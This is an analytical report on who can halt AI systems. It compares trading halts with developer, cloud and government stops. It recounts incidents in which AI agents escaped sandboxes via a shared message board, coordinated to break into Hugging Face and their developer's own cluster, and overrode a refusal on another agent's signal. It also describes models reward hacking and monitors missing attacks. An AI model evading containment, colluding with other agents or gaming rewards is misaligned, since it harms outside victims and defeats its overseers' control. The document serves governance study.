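# Layered authority to stop AI: developers, compute providers, governments and the missing international layer

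## How trading halts are layered, and what corresponds to them in AI

Stop authority is the recognised power to halt or restrict a running system, through ownership, contract or law. Several parties each hold some of this authority over artificial intelligence, and each forms a layer. The company that trained a model can switch it off. A compute provider, which runs the cloud servers or data centres where developers train models and customers use them, can cut off a customer. A national government can order either of them to act, within the limits of its laws. An international body with the power to order a halt across borders would be a fourth layer, but none exists.

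Share trading in the United States also has layers, which regulators and exchanges have spent years fitting together. A trading firm can stop its own orders (a firm halt), an exchange can cut off a firm or pause a share (a venue halt), and a common rule stops trading in all shares once prices have fallen far enough (a market-wide halt). Much of the present arrangement dates from 2010 and the years just after, a period that included the flash crash of 6 May 2010 and the failure of Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Regulators reconstructed both accidents in detail, which makes the stock market a better model for AI than a system that has never visibly failed.

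### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker-dealer, a firm that trades shares for customers and on its own account, and it handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

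The trouble started with a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left in its router, a program called SMARS. The router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. Power Peg relied on a counter that tallied the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, if anything called Power Peg, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was filled.

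In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme for retail investors that was due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes/no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed.

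When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg. Over about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders, in 154 stocks and for more than 397 million shares. The SEC's press release (2013) reports more than 4 million orders, while the settlement reports 4 million completed trades and gives no exact number of orders. Either figure works out to around 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. These positions cost it more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute the router ran. Other traders were also affected, as prices in 37 stocks moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

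Starting at 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 automated emails to a group of Knight staff. These warnings named the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Knight's lack of a link between measuring its positions and stopping its orders matters more for stop authority. Soon after the open, senior staff saw a very large position building up in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, displayed positions only after the trades had happened, and it lagged when volumes were high. It raised no automatic alerts and did not show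 the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them by heart. Knight had not put an automatic stop on its router, although it knew how to build one. One trading group elsewhere in the firm had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies that triggered when profit-and-loss limits were exceeded.

Knight had no procedures for an incident of this kind, and its technology team looked for the fault in the live system while orders kept flowing. In one attempted repair, the team made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, which switched on Power Peg there as well. The SEC concluded that the technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight ran the servers and had the right to turn them off without anyone else's permission.

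An earlier accident could have prompted a fix. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise, generated automated quotes from it on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders for other reasons. Its compliance reviews were similarly narrow, largely listing existing controls and confirming that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

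### Who can stop what in US share trading

Knight was already legally required to have a working stop. The market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which governs the firm halt, had applied to it since July 2011, and the Knight case was the first the SEC brought under the rule. The rule covers broker-dealers with direct access to an exchange or similar venue, and the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) sets out what its staff expect. The firm must have controls designed to block an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer past a credit limit or the firm past a capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that are out of range in price or size or that look like duplicates. If any electronic system is involved in carrying out the trade, the controls must be automatic.

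The firm sets its own limits using "reasonable business judgment" and must be able to show why it chose them. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires the controls to be under the firm's direct and exclusive control, with narrow exceptions, so a firm may use an exchange's tools but may not simply trust them. The chief executive must certify compliance every year. Knight's chief executive signed such a certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure, but because of a drafting error that nobody caught, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight was under a legal duty with a deadline and a required signature, and it still had no automatic limit on the router. A law requiring an AI company to be able to shut down its models could fail in the same way.

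An SEC roundtable discussed the venue halt in autumn 2012, soon after Knight failed. Lou Pastina, the NYSE's head of operations, called for a kill switch at the exchange that would halt a broker whose trading volume passed a set threshold (Flanagan 2012, *SEC Addresses Market Technology After Knight Debacle*). The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago had listed a kill switch among the measures that could have reduced Knight's losses, along with caps on the number of orders a firm may send in a given time.

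Exchanges now offer such switches. Nasdaq described its version in a 2020 guide for its trading firms. A firm sets a daily limit on the total value of its trades, or of its trades and open orders combined. The exchange keeps a running total and emails the firm when it reaches 50, 75, 85, 90 and 95 per cent of the limit. If the total exceeds the limit, the exchange disables the ports through which the firm enters orders and cancels its open orders, with a few exceptions. A firm can also trigger the switch deliberately by setting its limit below its current total. To regain access, the firm must telephone the exchange's trading desk.

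This is a weaker power than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. The firm chooses whether to sign up and where to set the limit, so the exchange acts on authority the firm has lent it. The NYSE group's version is also optional. The Federal Register (2023) describes limits through which firms, and the clearing firms that stand behind their trades, can authorise the exchange to act. According to PolicyRisk's *NYSE Brokers Get Risk Remote Control Upgrade* (2026), a summary of an official notice, the NYSE was still adjusting in March 2026 which brokers may set these limits and use the kill switch. Nasdaq keeps a separate total for each of its three share markets, and its switch neither counts nor cancels orders that have gone on to other exchanges. The switch works after the trades, on a best-efforts basis. A firm whose router spreads orders over many venues, as Knight's did, could lose its connection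 to one and keep trading at the rest.

An exchange can also pause trading in a single share. After the flash crash, the SEC approved a trial under which all exchanges paused trading in a share if its price moved 10 per cent or more within five minutes. Exchanges later added price bands, known as limit up-limit down, which keep trades inside a set range.

The market-wide halt depends on how far the S&P 500 index of large US companies has fallen since the previous day's close. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), a fall of 7 per cent (Level 1) or 13 per cent (Level 2) stops trading for at least 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent (Level 3) ends trading for the day. Levels 1 and 2 apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., and each can happen only once a day, so after a Level 1 halt the market keeps trading until the fall reaches 13 per cent. Level 3 applies at any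 time. Options exchanges also halt, and the NYSE's options markets nullify any trade made after the trigger.

Nobody has to decide whether to halt trading when the index crosses a trigger point. The exchanges calculate these points in advance each day, according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a page on the SEC's site for investors. The halt signal travels over the shared data processors that collect prices from all exchanges. When it arrives, the NYSE group's exchanges stop trading in all securities, according to CTA Plan's *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview*. The exchanges' authority to do this comes from their own rulebooks. All US share exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, adopted uniform rules in 2012, at first as a pilot, according to the Federal Register (2020). The top level therefore consists of many venues that have agreed in advance to halt at the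 same trigger points, with no one in command.

None of the three can replace the others. Knight was buying and selling in nearly equal dollar amounts, so a trigger based on the average of several hundred large companies' stocks was poorly suited to catching its error, even though the error moved 37 stocks sharply. A market-wide panic can happen without any firm breaking its limits.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

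In the flash crash, plenty of stops worked as designed and the market still broke down, because the stops did not happen together.

At about 2:40 p.m. on 6 May 2010, the main futures contract on the S&P 500, the E-mini, fell 5 per cent in five minutes and then recovered over the next ten. During that recovery, hundreds of individual shares and funds collapsed, some to a penny, before they too recovered. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010), then a senior adviser at the SEC but speaking for himself, describes how staff at the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the events. At 2:32 a large trader had begun selling 75,000 E-mini contracts through an algorithm with no limit on price or speed. Standing offers to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts that morning to 15,000 by 2:40 and about 1,000 a few minutes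 later.

The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) report that the exchange's "stop logic" paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds at 2:45:28. The mechanism acts when the latest trade would set off a chain of stop-loss orders (standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a given level) that would carry the price outside a fixed range, which for the E-mini was six points either way. After the pause, the price rebounded.

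CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, told Congress that the five-second pause helped cause the rebound. The company was defending its own product, but two facts support its account. The large seller had not left the market; it sold about half of its 75,000 contracts after 2:45, while the price was rising. CME's chart also shows that futures stopped falling at the pause, while the equivalent instruments in the share market, which had no such mechanism, kept falling steeply. Five seconds may have been enough for buyers to return, but a single afternoon cannot rule out that they would have returned anyway. The sequence does show that pausing futures did not stop the fall in the share market.

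A second claim about that day, that differences between exchanges' safeguards made the fall worse, has held up less well. The NYSE used liquidity replenishment points, which slowed trading in a share when its price moved too fast. Other venues trading the same share had no such device and continued at full speed. In May the preliminary report raised the possibility that this mismatch had sent orders away from the NYSE to venues with fewer buyers. It also recorded the opposite view, that the slowdown had drawn in buyers and softened the fall. The report noted that two exchanges had stopped routing orders to NYSE Arca shortly before 2:40, using a rule that lets an exchange bypass another that responds too slowly.

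The staff expected to hear a lot about both in their interviews that summer, but according to Berman they did not. The big trading firms had their own routing software and connected to each exchange directly. They said the NYSE's slow mode had not hampered their trading, although some took the number of slowdowns as a sign of how volatile the market had become. They cut back or stopped because they were hitting their own limits on positions, risk and losses, and could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data fault. Each stop was sensible on its own, but together they left hardly anyone to buy. Procter & Gamble was down 23 per cent one minute and 36 per cent the next.

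Berman compared the result to a stadium where everyone can see if the whole crowd stands or sits, but not if only half of it stands. He was repeating what firms had told him, and they had an interest in describing their withdrawal as prudent. Even so, his account fits the timing better than the early theory about the NYSE. The correction broadens the case for coordination, which now applies to halts by firms as much as to halts by trading venues. Regulators responded directly with a pause for single shares that applied the same rule everywhere.

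### The AI counterparts

A trained AI model of the kind discussed here is a set of numbers called weights. Running the model to produce outputs is called inference. Large models need a lot of specialised hardware for inference, so most people use them over the internet, on servers that belong to a developer or a compute provider. But anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models, and a deployer is an organisation that uses a model, usually someone else's, in its own product or work.

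An agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as code, browsers and online services, with little human involvement. It is the closest thing in AI to Knight's router, because both turn one instruction into a long series of smaller actions.

A stop also has a trigger and a scope. The trigger is the event, measurement or finding that permits or requires the stop. The scope can be as small as one request or as large as a country. The table pairs each level in share trading with the AI layer closest to it in scope.

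| Level in US share trading | Who acts, and on what trigger | What stops | Nearest AI counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm halt | The broker-dealer's own software, when an order breaks a credit, capital, price or size limit | That order, or all of the firm's orders | A developer or deployer blocks a request, suspends an account or withdraws a model |
| Venue halt | An exchange, when a firm passes the limit it has set for itself, or when one share moves too fast | The firm's access to that exchange, or trading in that share | A compute provider suspends a customer or shuts down a server cluster |
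| Market-wide halt | All exchanges under a common rule, when the S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent | All trading in US shares and their options | A government gives an emergency order, a binding instruction to restrict or halt a system before a full hearing |
| No equivalent: the common rule covers US markets only | – | – | An international body, if one had the power |

The third pair is the loosest match, because a market-wide halt starts automatically at a published threshold, while an emergency order requires an official to judge that the situation calls for one. Finance offers no model for the international layer, as the last row shows. Three other differences are more fundamental.

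AI activity has no gateway like an exchange. An order to buy shares has no effect until it reaches a trading venue. The United States has many venues, but they act as one gateway because they all monitor the same data feed and are legally bound to follow the same halt rule. A model can run on its developer's servers, several companies' clouds and a customer's own machines at once, and no shared signal tells them all to stop. A compute provider that cuts off a customer is like the exchange with the kill switch, which can close its own ports but cannot stop orders sent elsewhere.

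Models can also be copied. Knight controlled all eight servers that held its faulty code, so it could have ended the episode by disconnecting them, but nobody gave the instruction. A model's weights are a file. Some developers publish theirs for anyone to download, and a thief could steal weights that are not published. A developer can shut down the copies on servers it controls, but it cannot shut down the others and may not know where they are.

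Finally, stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. When Knight's router stopped sending orders, the firm was left with billions of dollars in positions it had never meant to take, and its loss came from those positions. Share trading has a partial remedy, because every trade leaves a record at a venue with rules for cancelling mistakes. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled trades made at prices 60 per cent or more away from those of 2:40 p.m. By the time someone halts an AI agent, it may have sent messages, deleted files, made payments or changed settings on another company's systems, and no venue has the power to cancel all of these. Halting an agent partway through a job can also cause damage, for instance by leaving a database half moved. If the agent has started other programs or scheduled tasks on other machines, those keep running after the model has stopped.

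## What AI developers can stop

A frontier developer holds the weights of its models and controls the software that serves them to customers, so it can stop more things, and stop them more precisely, than any other layer. The best-documented stops are at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three have written safety frameworks, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

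### From a single request to a training run

The narrowest stop is a refusal. A developer can train the model to decline certain requests, or add a classifier, a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks forbidden ones. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Perez (2026), describes how classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, diverted questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. No one has to order a refusal, because staff set the rule in advance. The rest of the service keeps running, and the user can rephrase the question or ask another company's model.

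With an agent, the same kind of stop can interrupt a long job. The safeguards on OpenAI's Astra model can slow, pause or stop a task, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Someone using ChatGPT may be able to review the flagged action, but if another company's software is calling the model, the task stops. OpenAI warned customers that this would sometimes happen to legitimate work.

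Suspending an account cuts off one customer and leaves the model running for everyone else. A banned user may return under another name, so suspension is only as effective as the developer's ability to tell its customers apart. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists both user verification and account moderation as possible safeguards against misuse.

A developer can also leave the model running and take away the tools it acts through. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then checked the other workloads individually, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Salesforce's MuleSoft offers deployers a similar "Agent Kill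 Switch", which can halt a request, a session, an agent or a whole company account and blocks the credentials the agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Removing a tool fails if the agent has found another way to do the same thing, as OpenAI's agents had.

To stop inference on a model altogether, the developer has to shut it down on every server the developer uses. Every customer loses access, but any outside copies keep running. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in this way in June 2026, after an order from the US government. If a fault is recent, the developer can instead go back to an earlier version, provided it has a saved copy of the older weights (a checkpoint, if saved partway through training) and a good idea of when the fault appeared. Customers keep a working service, but any flaw that both versions share remains.

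After withdrawing a public model, a developer can still run the models it is testing or keeps for its own research. Stopping internal use is a separate step that requires a complete list of the internal jobs using the model. A training pause is expensive and only delays the next model. Existing models can keep running, including the latest checkpoint of the model whose training was paused.

The companies have published much less about who may give these orders. When the system that monitors OpenAI's agents raises one of its most severe alerts, it pages staff from the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic has gone further in its test environments, where a classifier blocks the suspicious action and ends the task before alerting a human. For larger decisions, Anthropic's *Responsible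 Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer the final say over development and deployment plans. Google DeepMind assigns approval to "the appropriate governance function", without naming a person or committee.

### What the companies have committed to

Perez searched forty laws, standards and company policies on AI for provisions on stopping it. He found that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding the development or deployment of a model, but that none commits its company to halting a model already in operation. He read the latest versions: Anthropic's version 3.4 (July 2026), Google DeepMind's version 3.1 (April 2026) and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework.

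Anthropic's policy makes firm commitments to delay only for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic clearly leads its competitors with such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. The policy comes closest to addressing models already in use through the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. These must explain whether the benefits of models on the market justify their risks, but Anthropic has not set out what it would do if they did not.

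Google DeepMind requires approval before it releases a model that has reached one of its risk thresholds, and in some cases before high-risk internal use. Under its framework, the company "may" update its risk assessment or safeguards after release if it receives new information. Those safeguards include some of the narrow stops, such as account moderation, but the framework has no procedure for withdrawing a model.

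Perez records one exception to his finding. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that signs it agrees to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if the risks are not acceptable. OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices align with this code and with Californian law. But each signatory judges for itself whether the risks are acceptable, and the commitment concerns models on the market. It would not obviously have covered the model that did most of the damage in July 2026, which OpenAI never meant to release.

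A company can halt its own model without a clause that says so, because ownership gives it the authority. A clause could still give the company a reason to act when a halt is costly and the evidence is unclear, and give outsiders a standard to hold it to afterwards.

### Anthropic's two interruptions

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic disclosed two earlier interruptions. Both concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. A model may learn to collect the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking.

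In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs of this in a model named Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding too many disclaimers, to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, changed the training tasks and resumed training.

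The second interruption, in April, was a freeze of about a month on changes to training environments (the tasks, tools and scoring rules that a model trains on). Anthropic had been producing environments faster than it could vet them. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), which might teach a model to hide what it is doing. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than a tenth of the environments in use and reinstated them only once they were fixed.

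Only a developer could have made these stops, because nobody outside the company could have seen the notes or the environments. They are weaker evidence that a developer will stop when doing so harms its business. Anthropic did not have to take anything away from customers, and a model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product as well as less safe.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident's origins to May, when the company was training several research models for internal use only. It ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and in many cases gave them no internet access and no way to contact one another. The agents got around both restrictions through a shared internal service. On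 12 May one agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and by 26 May an agent had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May.

On 4 July heavy traffic from the agents took down the shared service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed the security hole it knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, so they repaired the service without dealing with the agents' use of it. A better-informed decision about restarting the evaluations might have prevented everything that followed.

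OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than it puts on public models, to measure what they could do. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the board. Agents that were stuck looked for solutions on outside systems, and on 11 July they began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. They eventually reached dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Many already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring system would reject it, so they kept going for days with no effect on their scores.

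Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that around 1,200 agents used the message board. Perez, drawing on the investigators' full report, says that 700 joined the attack. Some of the others refused to take part. Refusal is the fastest stop a developer has, but in one case a message from another agent was enough to undo it. The agent had paused because it recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

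Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's agents were still running. Between 13 and 19 July they turned to OpenAI's own networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. On 19 July a security alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluation runs. OpenAI linked the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure and nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. It announced its involvement the next day, and later quarantined the weights of the main model responsible.

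The outside investigation supports only part of this account. Two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days in total at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the period they were to examine, which ended on 13 July. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own report for the following week, when the agents were inside OpenAI's networks and the company had not yet noticed. Outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped check that report.

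A developer can stop an attack by its own AI only if it knows the attack is happening. Throughout the incident, OpenAI had the weights, the servers and the authority to stop the evaluation, while Hugging Face had none of these. OpenAI knew that the evaluation was under way, but not that it had turned into an attack. It was already using software to read the chain of thought in many of its training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations, where the software might have revealed the attack. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company used the investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour.

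Anthropic's monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in an outside company's environment. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts from such tests, after the tests had finished. More monitoring would help, but a monitor can also fail to flag harmful activity that it reviews. Axios reports that in an earlier test of Anthropic's system on 40 simulated attacks, the system missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

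### Astra and the August pauses

A test result led to OpenAI's next major stop. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing only those internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the secure environments first.

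Over the same period, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to Business Standard (2026). Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, including tests run by outside partners, and suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Some of these were still on hold at the end of August.

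The companies therefore halted more ongoing work than their frameworks require, so Perez's finding is about written commitments more than behaviour. But the halts fell almost entirely on research. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol and kept it available, although the model had also been involved in the Hugging Face incident on a smaller scale. OpenAI had a reasonable defence, since it found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Still, the episode doesn't show how readily a developer would voluntarily withdraw a product.

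### Why a developer might stop too late

A developer loses time and money as soon as it halts, while much of the harm that the halt prevents would have fallen on others. OpenAI reported that the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference being monitored. Pressure to keep going also affects small decisions. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use for longer than they should have.

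Competition also makes developers less willing to pause. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argues more fully in the policy itself that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their influence over safety. Google DeepMind similarly counts a release as less risky if other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards.

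This is a serious argument about pausing development, but it hardly applies to halting a system that is doing harm now. A competitor's progress would not have justified leaving the agents running inside Hugging Face. A framework could keep Anthropic's conditions on long pauses and still unconditionally require the developer to halt a running model in an emergency.

The strongest argument for leaving the decision to developers is that they have the best information. They see the training data, the chain of thought and the results of unreleased tests, and nobody outside Anthropic could have chosen which three days of training to discard. The July incident partly supports this argument. A regulator with the power to halt OpenAI's agents on 16 July would not have known to use it, because Hugging Face could not say whose agents they were. But OpenAI did not know either, although its own staff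 had seen warning signs in May. Developers' better access to information helps only if they collect it and pass it to someone who can order a stop.

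## What cloud and data-centre operators can stop

The outsider best placed to stop an AI developer or deployer is usually the company that rents it computers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest clouds, and some smaller companies rent out data centres built for AI. Much like a stock exchange, these compute providers sell access and can withdraw it.

A compute provider can intervene more directly than an exchange. An exchange could only have closed its ports to Knight's router, whereas a cloud company owns the servers its customers use and can shut down the program itself. But an exchange knows far more about what it is stopping, because every order arrives in a standard form with a price, a size and a firm's name, while a cloud customer can run whatever it likes on the machines it rents.

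### Six places to halt an agent

An agent has two main parts. The model produces text, which may include a request such as "send this email", and a separate program passes the request to the email account. Perez stresses that the model's output has no effect until the program acts on it. The program is conventional software, so whoever controls it can stop it by revoking a password or cutting a connection, for example, whatever the model produces. Perez identifies six points where someone could halt such a system.

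| Where the halt happens | Who usually controls it | What survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | The developer | Instructions the model has already issued, which the program may still carry out |
| The interfaces to tools and services | The deployer | The program, which may retry, pick another tool or find another route |
| The program's server | The deployer or a cloud company | The model, for everyone else who uses it; someone can also restart the program elsewhere |
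| The model's servers | The developer | The program, with any requests to tools that it has already sent |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Processors already in use, since export controls govern who acquires them and not how they run |
| The power supply | The utility or the data centre | Everything the agent has already done on other systems; the logs may not survive |

The attack on Hugging Face exposed a seventh point, which Perez adds in a note. This is the channel agents use to communicate with one another, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents set up.

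Perez puts the model's servers under the developer's control, which is fair for daily operation, but a developer that rents those servers shares control of them with their owner. A cloud company can therefore act directly on both kinds of server and on the power inside its own buildings. Cutting the power from outside may not shut down a data centre, because data centres keep batteries and generators for grid failures.

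### One agent on two clouds

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to restock its shops. The agent's program runs on cloud A, which the retailer rents, and calls a model on cloud B, which the model's developer rents. One night the agent starts placing the same order repeatedly with the retailer's suppliers.

Cloud A can shut down the server that runs the program, which is the most useful single step either cloud can take. But cloud software often restarts a failed program automatically on another machine, so cloud A may have to suspend the retailer's whole account. That would also stop the retailer's website and tills if they depend on the same account. The suppliers would still have the orders they received before the halt.

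Cloud B would find it harder to stop the agent. Its customer is the developer, and the retailer's requests arrive mixed with those of everyone else who uses the model. To stop the agent, cloud B would have to shut down servers that all those users depend on. Even then, the program on cloud A could keep sending orders that the model had already requested. If the retailer had set up a second model as a fallback, the program might switch to that one.

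Other parties control the precise stops in this example. The developer can cancel the key that identifies the retailer's requests, the suppliers can reject the retailer's login, and the retailer can withdraw the agent's permission to order. A sensible sequence would be to withdraw the permission to order, save the record of orders in progress, and then shut down the program. Neither cloud company could carry out that sequence alone or would know that it was needed. No law requires all these companies to coordinate. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and policies and found no provision for a halt at several points at once, and nothing in force that covered the servers, the processors or the power supply.

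### What the contracts allow

Compute providers' contracts already give them broad authority to stop their customers. In 2025, Amazon Web Services' customer agreement allowed Amazon to suspend all or part of a customer's access immediately upon notice if it determined that the customer's use posed a security risk to its services or to anyone else, could harm its systems or other customers, could create legal liability, or could be fraudulent.

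Under Google Cloud's terms from the same period, Google would ask a customer that broke the acceptable-use policy to correct the violation, and could suspend the service if the customer had not done so within 24 hours. Google could suspend the service immediately if it reasonably believed that the use might harm Google's services, network or other customers, if it suspected that an intruder had gained access, or if the law required it.

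Either contract would probably cover an agent that attacks other companies from rented servers. But Google's faster route mainly protects Google and its customers, so an attack on an outsider might fall under the 24-hour procedure. Twenty-four hours is a long time for an agent that can act many times a minute. Both contracts permit a suspension but, unlike an exchange's kill switch, set no automatic trigger. Neither obliges Amazon or Google to watch for a particular event or to act when it happens.

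Two suspensions show how this authority works, although neither involved a frontier developer. The first came on 10 January 2021, four days after the attack on the US Capitol, when Amazon suspended the social network Parler, which it said had failed to remove posts encouraging violence. Parler sued, arguing among other things that Amazon owed it 30 days' notice, but a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service, so the suspension stayed in force. Parler returned about five weeks later on another company's servers.

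The second case began in August 2025, when the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review and in September disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services, but continued its other work for the Israeli military. This stop was much narrower than Amazon's, and it was slow. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data out within days of the first article. Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's content and had relied on its own business records.

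### What an operator cannot see or separate

As Microsoft's statement suggests, the biggest weakness of this layer is that cloud companies promise not to look at what their customers store and run. Many customers encrypt their data, partly to hold the companies to that promise. Amazon could judge Parler's posts because they were public. An agent breaking into a server leaves no such public evidence, and the first complaint may come from the victim, as it did at Hugging Face.

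Operators can often recognise a large training run from its power use and network traffic, because it keeps thousands of processors busy for weeks and moves data among them in a regular pattern. But operators can learn little from these measurements about what a workload is for. An agent that restocks shops and an agent that steals passwords may use the same model on the same kind of server and draw the same power.

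Tools for stopping machines are much more advanced than tools for understanding what the machines are doing. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the readiness of tools that governments might use to halt AI, and described the grades as preliminary estimates. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours such a halt. They gave data-centre controls, including switches that disable chips, their top grade, meaning that no technological hurdle remains. They gave their lowest grade to software that monitors what the machines are running, and warned that developers might subvert it more easily than other methods. They also gave the top grade to sorting workloads by outside measurement, which seems generous if the aim is to pick out one harmful agent.

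Even an operator that knew which activity to stop might not be able to isolate it. Many customers share the same machines, and a single developer's account may carry requests from millions of people. A training run is easier to stop cleanly because it usually serves one customer, who can resume from the last checkpoint. Shutting down inference has an immediate effect on everyone using the model, which may include hospitals or power companies that have built it into their work.

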